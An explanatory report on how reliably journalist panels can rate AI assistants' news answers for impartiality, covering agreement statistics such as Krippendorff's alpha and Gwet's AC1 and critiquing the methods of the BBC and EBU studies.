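# How Reliably Expert Panels Can Judge Whether an AI Answer Is Impartial

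## What impartiality ratings measure and how agreement between raters is calculated

An impartiality rating is a person's verdict on whether a text treats the sides of a contested question fairly, without favoring one. Media researchers have collected these verdicts on newspapers and broadcasts for decades. Broadcasters, academics and AI companies now also ask journalists, policy specialists and paid members of the public to rate AI answers about politics and the news. Studies call these people coders, annotators, observers or judges, and this report uses "rater" for all of them.

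The value of a panel's verdicts depends on their reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which different raters, working separately, give the same item the same rating. Validity is the degree to which a rating measures what its users say it measures. Anyone with the ratings can calculate reliability, but there is no formula for validity.

### Four complaints about one answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their city should cap rent increases, and gets this (invented) reply:

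> Rent caps are a failed policy. A city council report found an alarming 12% fall in building permits in the two years after the cap took effect. Landlords say they can no longer afford repairs.

Suppose also that the council report gives the 12% figure without comment, that permits fell about as much in neighboring towns with no cap, and that tenants' groups support the policy.

A rater could complain that the answer gives landlords' views but not tenants'. This is partiality, the failure to treat the sides fairly. A rater could also object to the word "alarming", which the chatbot added but most readers will attribute to the council. This is editorializing, which means adding words that imply a view or value judgment not found in the cited source. The opening sentence states an opinion as fact. People dispute whether rent caps have failed, but the chatbot asserts it in its own voice and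 without a source. The permit figure is accurate but misleading because it lacks context about the neighboring towns.

Correcting one fault can leave the others in place. Without the word "alarming," the reply would still give only landlords' views, and adding a tenant's view would still leave the first sentence presenting an opinion as settled. Some cases are borderline. If the council report itself had mentioned the neighboring towns, leaving them out would also be a distortion, which means misrepresenting a source by error, altered quotation, omission or wrong attribution. All the faults in this reply favor the case against rent control, and that shared direction is its slant. An answer can editorialize without a consistent slant, for instance by calling one side's figures alarming and the other side's encouraging.

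These distinctions directly affect how often raters agree. Two people asked only "Is this answer impartial?" will probably both say no to the rent reply. But if an answer's single fault is the word "alarming", a rater who thinks impartiality means balance between the sides may pass it, while one who thinks it means restrained language may fail it. They disagree because they understood the question differently, even though they read the text the same way. Asking separate questions about separate faults, as the BBC did with its journalists, reduces this sort of disagreement but doesn't remove it.

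### Why there is no answer key

A rater can check the 12% figure against the council report, but no document shows whether the landlords' sentence makes the answer unfair or how much context would have been enough.

Klaus Krippendorff, the communication scholar whose agreement score most of this field uses, distinguishes three meanings of reliable data in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program. Stability means that a rater who judges the same text again gives the same verdict. Replicability means that other raters, working independently from the same instructions, reach that verdict too. Accuracy means that the verdict matches a trusted standard. Accuracy is the strongest evidence of the three, but as Krippendorff points out, trusted standards are rarely available, and a study that had one for every text would hardly need raters. Researchers therefore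 rely on replicability.

An organization can set its own standard by treating a senior editor's verdict as correct, or by writing rules for neutrality, as the evaluation company Forum AI has done. It can then calculate raters' accuracy against that standard, but the result measures how closely they match the editor or the rules, not whether the editor is impartial.

### Reliability and validity can fail separately

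Raters can agree perfectly on ratings that don't measure impartiality. If they are told to mark an answer impartial whenever it gives each side the same number of words, within ten percent, any two careful raters will reach the same verdicts, and their agreement score will be perfect. But their ratings measure length, so they will also pass an answer that gives half its words to the claim that vaccines cause autism.

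Methodologists worry more about agreement that comes from shared prejudice. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, the standard survey of the subject for language researchers, Artstein and Poesio warn that good agreement cannot ensure validity because two observers of an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Raters who all share a profession or vote the same way can agree about an answer for reasons that have little to do with the answer itself.

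It is harder for ratings to be valid without being reliable. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a prerequisite for showing validity, because if raters are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the rating scheme does not suit the material. Still, individual ratings can be unreliable while their average is valid in a limited sense. Suppose thirty people of mixed politics rate the fairness of an answer from 1 to 7. The question asks about the right thing, but the scores range from 2 to 6 because people read quickly and use the scale differently. No single rating is very informative, but if another thirty people would produce nearly the same average, and the errors do not all lean one way, the average may be a decent measure of perceived fairness. Similarly, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, explain that Cronbach's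 alpha, which is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha, suits the reliability of an average taken across observers but does not show whether the observers agree with one another. A study that publishes only panel averages can therefore report a reliable result even when any one panelist's rating of any one answer is close to noise, but it cannot present those individual ratings as findings.

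### Krippendorff's alpha

A simple measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters match. Some matches would occur even if neither rater had read the texts, and how many depends on the task. Two people who answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins will agree on half the items on average, and two who pick at random from three equally likely categories will agree on a third.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by working with disagreement:

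α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ, the observed disagreement, is the share of pairs of ratings on the same item that do not match. Dₑ, the expected disagreement, is how often two ratings would differ if drawn at random from a pool of all raters' ratings on all items. If raters never disagree, Dₒ is zero and alpha is 1. If they disagree as often as random draws from the pool would, alpha is 0. If they disagree more often than that, for example because they read the instructions in opposite senses, alpha is negative. In the smallest example in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two observers give the same yes-or-no verdict on six out of ten items, and alpha is 0.095, barely above chance.

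Another score used in the literature is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters. It starts from the share of ratings that match and estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each category, whereas alpha pools the two raters' ratings. Artstein and Poesio find that choosing between kappa and scores that pool the raters seldom makes much difference in practice.

#### Near misses on a scale

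Many impartiality questions have graded answers, such as "no issues", "some issues" and "significant issues". A disagreement between "none" and "some" is smaller than one between "none" and "significant", so analysts give more weight to ratings that are further apart when they calculate observed disagreement (Dₒ) and expected disagreement (Dₑ). Krippendorff's method calculates the distance between two ratings by adding the number of ratings the whole panel gave at every point between them to half the number given at each end, then squaring the total. A disagreement therefore counts for more when it spans a part of the scale that the panel used often.

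In a similar rating task described by Hayes and Krippendorff, five observers read 40 newspaper articles about a local election and judged whether the tone of each made the challenger look like a sure loser (0), somewhat competitive (1), competitive (2) or a likely winner (3). When the scale is treated as ordered, a disagreement between 0 and 1 gets a weight of 2,025, and one between 0 and 3 gets about 17,292, more than eight times as much. Most of the observers' disagreements were one step apart, and no two observers gave the same article a 0 and a 3. The panel's alpha is 0.76 with the ordered scale, compared with 0.48 when only exact matches count as agreement.

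This large gap comes only from a software setting. The ordered version suits an ordered scale because it takes into account how far apart the ratings are, which the exact-match version ignores. But anyone comparing two studies needs to know which version each one reports, because a panel that used a four-point scale and ordinal weights can look far more consistent than a panel that answered yes or no, even if both panels read equally carefully.

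#### Missing ratings

Members of large panels rarely rate every item. In the election example, the observers gave 159 ratings out of a possible 200. Alpha can still be calculated when ratings are missing because it compares pairs of ratings within each item, using however many ratings the item has. Analysts weight the pairs so that each rating counts once, regardless of how many observers rated the same item. They exclude any item with a single rating, since there is nothing to compare it with. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four observers gave 41 of a possible 48 ratings across twelve items. One item had only one rating, which left 40 usable ratings.

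If a broadcaster collects 3,000 ratings but only 200 of the answers had two raters, the agreement score describes only those 200 answers. It applies to the rest only if they are a representative sample of all the answers.

### The same 92%, two different scores

Two raters might each read 100 AI answers, flag those that editorialize, and agree on 92. The table shows two ways this could happen, one where editorializing is rare and one where it is common. The columns differ only in prevalence, the share of items that fall in a category.

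| | Rare fault | Common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters flag the answer | 4 | 46 |
| Only rater A flags it | 4 | 4 |
| Only rater B flags it | 4 | 4 |
| Neither flags it | 88 | 46 |
| Agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Observed disagreement, Dₒ | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Expected disagreement, Dₑ | 0.148 | 0.503 |
| Alpha | 0.46 | 0.84 |

In the rare-fault column, the two raters give 200 ratings in total. Both flag the same four answers, which makes 8 flags, and they disagree on eight others, which adds 8 more, so the pool holds 16 flags and 184 passes. The chance that two ratings drawn at random from this pool differ is 2 × 16 × 184 divided by 200 × 199, or 0.148. The raters actually differ on 8 of the 100 answers, a rate of 0.080. Dividing 0.080 by 0.148 gives 0.54, and alpha is 1 minus that, or 0.46. In the common-fault column, the pool holds 100 flags and 100 passes, so two random ratings differ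 about half the time, and the same eight disagreements are a much smaller fraction of the number expected by chance.

Two people who each flagged 8% of the answers at random would still agree on about 85 out of 100, nearly always because both passed the answer. The real raters agreed on 92, which is only slightly better than chance. If flags and passes were equally common, random raters would agree on 50, and 92 would be much better than chance.

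Artstein and Poesio give a shortcut that helps explain the low score. When a category is rare and two raters use it about equally often, the score is close to the share of one rater's flags that the other repeats. In the rare-fault column, rater A flags eight answers and rater B confirms four of them. So when A finds editorializing in an answer, there is a 50% chance that B does too, although the panel has 92% agreement. In the common-fault column, B confirms 46 of A's 50 flags.

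Artstein describes an extreme case, a project in which annotators searched scientific text for passages that rename a gene. Only about 200 of the more than 19,000 words and symbols belonged to such passages. Two annotators could each mark 200 words and symbols, with none in common, and still agree on 98% of the text.

### How high is high enough

Krippendorff's advice has become stricter over the years. Artstein and Poesio trace a convention in language research to a book he published in 1980. Under this convention, a score above 0.8 is good and one between 0.67 and 0.8 allows tentative conclusions. They add that his original wording about 0.67 was much more cautious than the convention, and that by 2004 he was calling even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". According to ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, Krippendorff recommends in the 2019 edition of his textbook that researchers aim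 for 1, not accept data below 0.667, and in most cases treat data at 0.800 or above as reliable. ATLAS.ti advises stricter limits where a wrong result could endanger someone's life.

A more lenient set of labels for kappa comes from medicine. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists the ranges that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977: zero or below is poor, up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and above 0.80 almost perfect. They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a guide.

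The two scales label the same scores differently in the range where subjective judgments tend to fall. Alpha and kappa both round to 0.46 for the rare-fault column, so a press release could truthfully report "moderate agreement" while Krippendorff's rule would have the researchers set the data aside. A kappa of 0.65 is "substantial" on one scale and unacceptable on the other. Neither set of thresholds is derived mathematically, and the score itself is more informative than its label. Krippendorff's thresholds are meant for scholars who want to draw conclusions from rated texts. A company that announces its model is impartial is also drawing such a conclusion, so his thresholds are the fairer standard for that announcement. They are probably too strict for a rough first check of whether a new question makes sense to raters.

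### The quarrel over rare categories

Not everyone accepts that the rare-fault raters deserve a 0.46. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) describes alpha as dominant in communication research and kappa in other fields, and reports that complaints about both have multiplied since 2013. The broadest criticism is in *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, by Zhao, Liu and Deng (2016). They examined 22 agreement scores and found 24 assumptions behind them, most of which nobody had examined before. They illustrated the consequences with 13 paradoxes and nine "abnormalities", and concluded that the field needs a new score. A follow-up paper, *We Agreed to Measure Agreement*, singles out alpha as the score that rests on the most unrealistic assumptions about how raters behave and produces the most paradoxes. The charge has some appeal because alpha calculates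 expected disagreement as if verdicts were assigned at random from a pool, which is not how conscientious journalists reach them.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a replacement for the standard chance-corrected scores. In Gwet's motivating example, two raters judge 125 cases. Both say "present" for 118 and they disagree on the other seven. They agree 94% of the time, yet Scott's pi, a standard chance-corrected score that nearly equals Krippendorff's alpha for data like these, is −0.03. Gwet considered this result absurd and attributed it to how the score estimates chance agreement. Gwet argues that agreement is due to chance only when at least one rater is guessing, and that raters guess on an unknown portion of the cases, not all of them.

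The resulting score, AC1, has the form (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), like kappa. For a yes-or-no question, Gwet sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items the raters flag. It peaks at 0.5 when flags and passes are equally common and falls toward zero as flags become rare. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this limit of 0.5 holds even if some raters answer completely at random. In kappa and alpha, chance agreement instead approaches 1 as a category becomes rare.

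In the table above, the rare-fault raters have a much lower alpha than the other pair but a higher AC1. With 8% of ratings flagged, 2p(1 − p) is 0.147, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.147) / (1 − 0.147), or about 0.91. With half the ratings flagged, AC1 is 0.84, the same as alpha.

Krippendorff's reply to Zhao, Liu and Deng was combative. *We Agreed to Measure Agreement* quotes it as attributing most of their discoveries to "strange, almost conspiratorial uses of language", and reports that Krippendorff stood by alpha as the standard measure. The defense rests on how Krippendorff defines zero. Alpha is 0 when observers cannot tell the items apart or assign values at random, and Hayes and Krippendorff explain that the ratings then have no statistical relation to the items. On this reading, the shuffled pool is a baseline for comparison and not a claim about how raters behave. Artstein and Poesio defend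 low scores for skewed data in much the same way. Reliability implies being able to distinguish between categories. When one category covers nearly everything, raters can reach high agreement, and even high accuracy, by assigning the common label without looking, so only items in the rare category test whether raters can tell the categories apart.

For impartiality ratings, the defenders of alpha have the better case. First, people commission these panels to find faulty answers, but AC1 stays high even when the raters find entirely different ones. Gwet's formula gives about 0.98 for Artstein's two annotators, who marked 200 words each and had none in common. In Gwet's 125 cases, too, the raters never agree on an "absent". Second, Gwet's model assumes that a rater either knows the true category or guesses, and that a rater who knows is always right, so Gwet's table of possible outcomes has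 zeros in the cells where two certain raters disagree. That assumption might be nearly true of a psychiatrist's diagnosis, but when people judge impartiality, it is normal for two of them to be certain and flatly disagree, and those disagreements are the most important to detect.

The critics are still right that an alpha of 0.46 does not mean half the panel's verdicts are worthless. The panel may be sound on the 88 answers that both raters passed, but a reader who sees only the 0.46 will not guess that. Publishing the raw counts settles most of the argument, because anyone can compute whichever score they prefer from the four numbers in a column of the table. If the counts are not published, the agreement rate and the prevalence are enough to recover alpha, to within rounding, for two raters and a yes-or-no question. The Landis and Koch labels should not be applied to AC1 values. *Some common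 statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the two kinds of score are not comparable, and calling the rare-fault raters' 0.91 "almost perfect" shows how the labels can mislead.

### Why a small double-rated sample proves little

Having two experts rate each answer doubles the cost, so studies often have a second rater check only a small part of the material. The agreement score from that part is an estimate, and it is unreliable for rare faults.

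Alpha in the rare-fault column depends almost entirely on twelve answers, the four that both raters flag and the eight they dispute. It would rise to 0.64 if both raters had flagged two of the disputed answers, and fall to 0.24 if they had disagreed on two of the four they both flagged. The same changes in the common-fault column move alpha only between 0.80 and 0.88. Artstein and Poesio describe a large-sample approximation that Cohen offered for kappa. Applied here, it gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8 for the rare fault and about 0.73 to 0.95 for the common one. One hundred double-rated answers are therefore too few to distinguish the rare-fault panel from a nearly useless one or a nearly acceptable one.

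Hayes and Krippendorff calculate intervals for alpha by bootstrapping. A computer draws a new set of rating pairs at random from the existing ones, calculates alpha, repeats this 10,000 times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. For the 40 election articles, the range is 0.71 to 0.81. The most useful figures in their output are the probabilities that the true alpha is below a given level, which are 95% for 0.80 and about 1% for 0.70. This method may still make a small study look more reliable than it is. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) reports that the usual estimate of alpha and the usual intervals both have substantial drawbacks at the smaller sample sizes that are realistic for researchers. It proposes a jackknife method, which recalculates alpha with parts of the data left out, to get intervals whose actual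 coverage is closer to the stated level.

According to the ATLAS.ti guidance, two raters using four equally common categories need at least 81 codings to test for an alpha of 0.667 at the usual 5% significance level, and 139 to test for 0.800. Unequal categories require more. The guidance also includes a rule of thumb that each category should be common enough in the sample to produce five agreements by chance alone. Two raters who each flag 8% of answers at random will flag the same answer 0.64% of the time, so five chance agreements require about 780 answers. Few expert panels have two raters judge that many. Panels can instead choose a sample with more suspect answers than usual, which makes the estimate more stable. The resulting alpha then describes the enriched sample, and analysts have to reweight it before they apply it to ordinary output.

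### What training does to the score

When raters agree poorly, the natural remedy is to bring them together to discuss examples, argue, and learn what the organizer means by "editorializing". They nearly always agree better in the next round, and part of the gain is real, because a rater who had confused editorializing with distortion will stop doing so.

But suppose a senior editor remarks during the session on the rent answer that quoting landlords is always a warning sign, and all the raters write it down. From then on they all flag answers that quote landlords, so alpha rises. If the editor's rule is a poor guide to fairness, the ratings have become less valid, but the higher agreement score won't reveal the problem.

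Krippendorff's ATLAS.ti guide lists practices that produce what it calls deceptively high agreement: choosing close acquaintances or people with a stake in the result as raters, training them thoroughly without documenting the training, letting them discuss how to interpret the instructions, and settling doubts by consensus. Agreement reached this way doesn't show that outsiders with the same written instructions would get the same results. Adjudication, in which a senior person decides the cases where raters differ, may improve a dataset's final labels, but an agreement score has to be calculated from the ratings before anyone intervened.

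Artstein and Poesio caution against using experts as raters, especially long-term collaborators, who may agree because they know the purpose of the research rather than because the instructions are clear. Krippendorff wants raters whose qualifications are common enough that others could replace them. He also wants enough raters to reflect the diversity of the people who will have to understand the results, and adds that two may not be enough. A panel of eminent specialists does not easily meet either condition. Its members are chosen because they are hard to replace, and a dozen people who have spent their careers in the same few newsrooms or policy institutes may share assumptions that did not come from their training as raters.

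The strength of a panel's agreement as evidence also depends on who is on the panel. Artstein and Poesio give the example of an investor who consults two stock analysts, one inclined to say buy and the other inclined to say sell. The two will agree less often than a like-minded pair would, so their advice is less reproducible, but when they do agree, the investor has better reason to act on it. The same should hold when a rater on the left and a rater on the right both find an answer unfair to the landlords. A panel with mixed political views will usually have a lower alpha, while a panel chosen or trained to agree can reach 0.9 without showing that raters with opposing views would reach the same verdicts.

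## Broadcasters' journalists rate AI answers about the news

In December 2024 the BBC put 100 questions about the news to four AI assistants and had 45 of its own journalists rate the answers. In mid-2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a larger version with 271 journalists from 22 organizations. Both studies found a high rate of faults. Neither reported enough about its raters to show whether a second journalist would have faulted the same answers.

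### The BBC study

The BBC's researchers drew the questions from topics that people had searched for on Google over the previous year, such as "What caused the Valencia floods?", "Is vaping bad for you?" and "What did Labour promise?" They put the questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, each time asking the assistant to use BBC News sources where possible. The BBC normally blocks these assistants from its website but lifted the blocks for the study. Its report, *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*, came out in February 2025. The BBC knew of no earlier study in which journalists reviewed assistants' answers about the news.

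For each question, a journalist who covered the subject rated all four answers, after the researchers had removed the assistants' names and shuffled the order. This design is good for comparing assistants, because a harsh rater is harsh on all of them. It is less useful for estimating how common a fault is, since that estimate still depends on how many harsh raters took part.

The journalists rated each answer on seven criteria: accuracy, sourcing, impartiality, the separation of opinion from fact, editorializing, context, and the treatment of BBC content. For nearly all criteria, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". The form defined a significant accuracy issue as one that could materially mislead the reader, and a lesser issue as one that would not. The impartiality question was "How impartial is the response as an answer to the question?",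 and the published appendix does not define significant or lesser issues for it.

The BBC's main finding was that 51% of answers had a significant issue of some kind. The report's text gives no overall figure for impartiality, but the appendix has the counts for each assistant.

| Assistant | Answers | Significant impartiality issues | At least some impartiality issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 84 | 10 (12%) | 38 (45%) |
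| Copilot | 84 | 14 (17%) | 49 (58%) |
| Gemini | 72 | 18 (25%) | 34 (47%) |
| Perplexity | 83 | 7 (8%) | 44 (53%) |
| All | 323 | 49 (15%) | 165 (51%) |

The ranking changes with the threshold. If only significant issues count, Perplexity did best and Gemini did worst. If any issue counts, ChatGPT did best, Perplexity came third and Copilot did worst. With about 80 answers per assistant, most of these gaps are small enough to be chance, although the one between Gemini and Perplexity on significant issues probably isn't. A rater who is unsure where "some" ends and "significant" begins can therefore change which assistant looks most partial, even if their view of which answers have issues stays the same.

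The assistants refused 13 of the 400 requests, which left 387 answers. The BBC says its journalists reviewed 362, but its tables cover only 323, and it doesn't explain the difference. The percentages in the text are based on the 323 answers. For example, the report says that 46% of Gemini's answers had significant accuracy issues, which is 33 out of 72. If none of the 39 answers missing from the tables had a significant impartiality issue, the overall rate would be 14%, and if all of them did, it would be 24%. The missing answers probably have a small effect on the rate, but readers can't check this.

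The 15% figure also depends on the mix of questions. An answer about assisted dying has much more room for partiality than one about the causes of a flood. The BBC picked topics that its audience was curious about, whether or not they were controversial, so the rate for contested political questions alone could be well above 15%.

### One sentence about agreement

The BBC's only statement about reliability is that "a small inter-rater agreement test, using Krippendorff's Alpha, showed moderate agreement." It doesn't give the score, the number of answers or raters, or a breakdown by criterion. It also doesn't say whether the second raters specialized in the same subjects, or whether the calculation counted ratings close together on the scale as partial agreement.

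If "moderate" is the Landis and Koch label, the score was between 0.41 and 0.60, which is below the minimum Krippendorff recommends. But the BBC may have used the word in its everyday sense, perhaps for a score of 0.65 or 0.7.

A reader can fairly conclude that at least two journalists rated some of the same answers and that they agreed more often than chance would predict, though far from perfectly. The sentence doesn't show that they agreed about impartiality. Agreement on accuracy and sourcing was probably easier to reach, because a journalist can check a date or a quotation against the cited article. A single score for all the criteria could hide very poor agreement on the more subjective ones.

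Pooling the criteria can even make raters appear to agree when they don't. The BBC's journalists found at least some accuracy issues in 72% of answers and at least some editorializing in 29%. If two raters flagged answers at those rates but picked the answers at random, their alpha would be zero on each criterion separately. Putting both criteria into one calculation would raise alpha to about 0.18, because both raters flag accuracy more often than editorializing. It is unclear from the sentence whether the BBC pooled its ratings this way.

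Suppose instead that the moderate score does apply to the 49 significant impartiality flags. With 15% of answers flagged and an alpha between 0.41 and 0.60, an equally strict second journalist would repeat between half and two-thirds of the first one's flags, or roughly 25 to 32 of the 49, and would flag some 17 to 24 other answers instead. The overall rate would still be 15%, but the list of flagged answers would be quite different. So even on this favorable reading, the study is much stronger evidence for roughly how often BBC journalists object to AI answers than for the verdict on any one answer.

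### A larger study without an impartiality question

The second study covered 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. The broadcasters agreed on 30 core questions, including "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Each broadcaster translated the questions where necessary, asked the assistants to use its own news as a source, and had its own journalists rate the answers. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, did this in both Finnish and Swedish, so there are 23 sets of ratings. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the journalists rated 2,709 answers to the core questions and 353 answers to extra questions on local and national news. Of the core answers, 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Opinion presented as fact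 and editorializing each affected 6%.

There is no figure for impartiality because the EBU removed the question without giving a reason. Journalists rated accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorializing and context. The faults in the invented answer about rent caps would now fall under three of these headings, but no rater would judge whether the answer as a whole is fair.

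Separate questions probably help raters agree, but the new categories mix partiality with other faults. Czech Radio's journalists faulted a Copilot answer about Chinese exports because it drew on a debate between two people and gave only one person's view. VRT, a Belgian broadcaster, faulted ChatGPT for saying that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 weather disasters, because researchers had enough information to study only 29 of them. Both are failures of context, so the 14% doesn't separate the Czech complaint about one-sidedness from the Belgian one about a misleading statistic. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the faults the journalists found, lists missing viewpoints as a distinct problem that can leave an answer "lacking due impartiality". But the Toolkit drew its categories from the finished ratings, and the study doesn't report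 how many answers had that problem.

Journalists had to say whether an answer that used their organization's news introduced "editorialization or opinions attributed to your organization". This wording covers two faults, both of which damage the broadcaster. An assistant can editorialize and cite the broadcaster, as ChatGPT did when it called President Trump's methods of setting tariffs "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. It can also invent an opinion for the broadcaster, as Gemini did when it listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics. An equally loaded answer that relied only on other publishers would not count, and the 6% is a share of only the 2,221 answers that used or claimed to use the broadcaster's own material. The figure measures the risk that readers will blame a broadcaster for an assistant's opinions, which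 is reasonable for broadcasters to study, but it doesn't show how often AI answers editorialize overall.

### The quality check

The EBU's description of its methods includes no agreement score, but it does explain how journalists were prepared and how their ratings were checked. Journalists received written and video briefings, definitions of each question, and examples of the difference between "some issues" and "significant issues". A project team at each broadcaster then checked whether the journalist had clear evidence for each significant issue and had put it in the right category. The teams settled inconsistencies by comparing similar cases and, if necessary, asking the original journalist or the central project team. The central team then checked the data again.

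This check is much better at removing false alarms than at finding problems the journalist missed. A team that reviews every significant flag will see the weak ones, but it has no routine reason to reopen an answer that the journalist passed. Comparing similar cases may have turned up a few missed problems.

In a hypothetical case, 10 of a broadcaster's 100 answers actually present opinion as fact. Its journalists catch six of them, miss four, and wrongly flag three others. A perfect check of the flags removes the three mistakes, and the broadcaster reports 6%. Without the check it would have reported 9%, which is closer to the true rate, but only because the wrong flags partly offset the misses. So the published rates are too low if the checking was sound and the journalists missed many problems. But if the checkers shared the journalists' blind spots or strictness, they would have confirmed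 flags that an outsider would reject.

The EBU did not publish how many flags the teams overturned, which would have given some evidence about reliability. Overturning 5% would suggest that colleagues mostly saw the same faults, while overturning 40% would suggest that they often disagreed. Even then, the checkers knew the first journalist's verdict, so they were more likely to agree than two people working separately.

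Time was an obstacle to more double rating, since journalists reported that a single answer could take several hours to check. Still, if each of the 271 journalists had rated one extra answer that a colleague had already rated, the EBU would have had 271 double-rated answers, a tenth of the core set. The resulting alpha would have been informative for faults in general but imprecise for a fault as rare as opinion presented as fact, where a score of 0.5 would have had a margin of about 0.2 either way.

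The check also makes the one comparison over time harder to interpret. The BBC took part in both studies, and the share of its answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Opinion presented as fact fell from 12% to 3%. The assistants may well have improved, but part of the fall could come from the review of flags after rating, since the BBC's first report mentions no such review. The questions for the second study were also chosen further in advance, so they covered fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. And the 51% is the BBC's original headline figure, which included answers whose only significant issue was impartiality. The 2025 form had no impartiality question, so such answers could have dropped out of the count. The EBU acknowledges small differences in method and definition and treats the comparison as a sign of the general direction, and the evidence supports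 little more than that.

### Why broadcasters' results differed so much

One broadcaster's journalists found significant issues in 26% of answers and another's found them in 67%. The EBU publishes these extremes but not the results for each broadcaster. Some spread is inevitable in sets this small. The table compares the lowest and highest results the EBU reported with those that would be typical if all 23 sets had the same underlying rate and differed only by luck.

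| Significant issue | Overall rate | Average answers per set | Lowest and highest expected by chance | Lowest and highest reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% | 118 | 36% to 54% | 26% to 67% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 118 | 3% to 11% | 1% to 17% |
| Editorializing | 6% | 97 | 2% to 11% | 2% to 15% |

For issues of any kind, chance is not a plausible explanation, because both extremes are more than four standard errors from the average. For opinion presented as fact, a top result of 17% would occur by chance in well under 1% of such studies. Chance is harder to rule out for editorializing. If every set had 97 answers, chance alone would produce a top result of about 15% between 3% and 7% of the time. But some sets were smaller, because assistants used some broadcasters' material much less than others', and smaller sets make extreme results more likely. A report that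 one country's assistants were seven times more prone to editorializing than another's might therefore reflect mostly noise.

One of several possible causes of the larger differences is that the broadcasters rated different answers. Each broadcaster named itself in its prompts, which may have changed the assistants' answers. When Radio-Canada asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT answered that he was, mainly against Canada and Mexico. Perplexity's answer to VRT gave the European Union as the main target. Translation may also have changed some of the questions. The core list has "Is climate change getting better?", but the printed example from the German broadcaster ARD is "Can climate change be stopped?", which invites a more opinionated answer.

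The assistants also seem to have worked better in some languages. Answers in English were more likely to include at least one source link. The researchers found this by searching the text for "http", so the result doesn't depend on how strict the raters were. Since an answer without links counted as having a significant sourcing issue, some of the spread between 26% and 67% must come from differences in the answers.

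Differences in raters' strictness probably account for some of the rest. The EBU says that organizations interpreted the questions and scale differently, and that this probably contributed. Each set had about a dozen journalists, so a few severe ones could move the result. The "any kind" figure is especially sensitive to strictness because an answer needs only one flag to count. If a rater wrongly flags 3% of sound answers on each of five independent criteria, about 14% of sound answers will be marked as having a significant issue, compared with about 5% if the rater wrongly flags 1% on each.

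The published data can't show how much each cause contributed, because the study didn't have different broadcasters rate the same answers. It could have done this without translators, since 14 of the 23 sets of answers shared a language with at least one other. BBC, CBC, Deutsche Welle and NPR worked in English; ARD, ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF worked in German; three others worked in French, two in Dutch and two in Swedish. If journalists who shared a language had each rated a few of the same answers, any difference in their flags could only have come from the raters.

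The spread doesn't undermine the study's main claim. In its press release, the EBU (2025) said that AI assistants "routinely misrepresent news content" in every language, territory and platform tested. Even in the lowest result, about a quarter of answers had significant issues. The claim would be wrong only if every panel were far too strict, and many of the published faults are beyond dispute, such as naming Pope Francis as the current pope after he had died. But the spread does make the 45% figure imprecise. It averages over 23 standards of strictness as well as 23 sets of answers, so a different group of broadcasters could have arrived at 35% or 55% for the same assistants. The EBU warns against using the results to compare countries or languages, and it should also warn against treating a change of a few points in the next round as progress.

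### Would another editor flag "strict" or "positive"?

Both reports print examples with the journalists' reasons, which makes it possible to ask how another editor might have rated them.

When the BBC asked who could use a proposed assisted dying law in England and Wales, Copilot said that the person must be expected to die within six months and must make two witnessed declarations, that two doctors must confirm the person is eligible, and that a High Court judge must review the case. It then said that the law "includes strict safeguards to prevent coercion". The BBC journalist objected that some people do not believe the safeguards are strict enough, and that the answer did not make clear that "strict" was the opinion of Kim Leadbeater, the MP who had introduced the bill.

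Most editors in Britain would probably object to that word, because the strength of the safeguards was a central point of dispute and the answer repeated the sponsor's description without attributing it. But they might disagree about which of the BBC's criteria it failed. The journalist called it editorializing, but the judgment was Leadbeater's, quoted in the source, so it fits better as opinion presented as fact. An editor who cared most about the absent critics would choose context. Editors could also disagree about how serious the fault was. Some might pass the answer because it had just set out the safeguards in detail and went on to mention "strong opinions on both sides". The BBC printed the comment without the ratings, so its journalist's view of the severity is unknown.

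The Dutch broadcaster NOS/NPO flagged a ChatGPT answer for describing "positive developments" and "positive steps in the fight against climate change". It argued that "positive" is a value judgment, because one person may welcome measures that another considers inadequate or harmful. The answer gave no source for these claims, but most of the sources it did cite were NOS articles, so readers might have attributed the word to NOS.

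Agreement seems less likely here. The flag fits the literal definition of editorializing, but the core question was "Is climate change getting better?", which is hard to answer without calling some development good or bad. An editor could reasonably read "positive" as meaning that emissions or warming had slowed, much as business reporters call a rise in orders positive without taking a political side. Another could reply that the "steps" were policies, and that calling a contested policy positive endorses it. Both readings are competent, but they differ on whether an impartial writer may take limiting climate change for granted as a goal. A longer briefing would settle that only if its writers chose a side.

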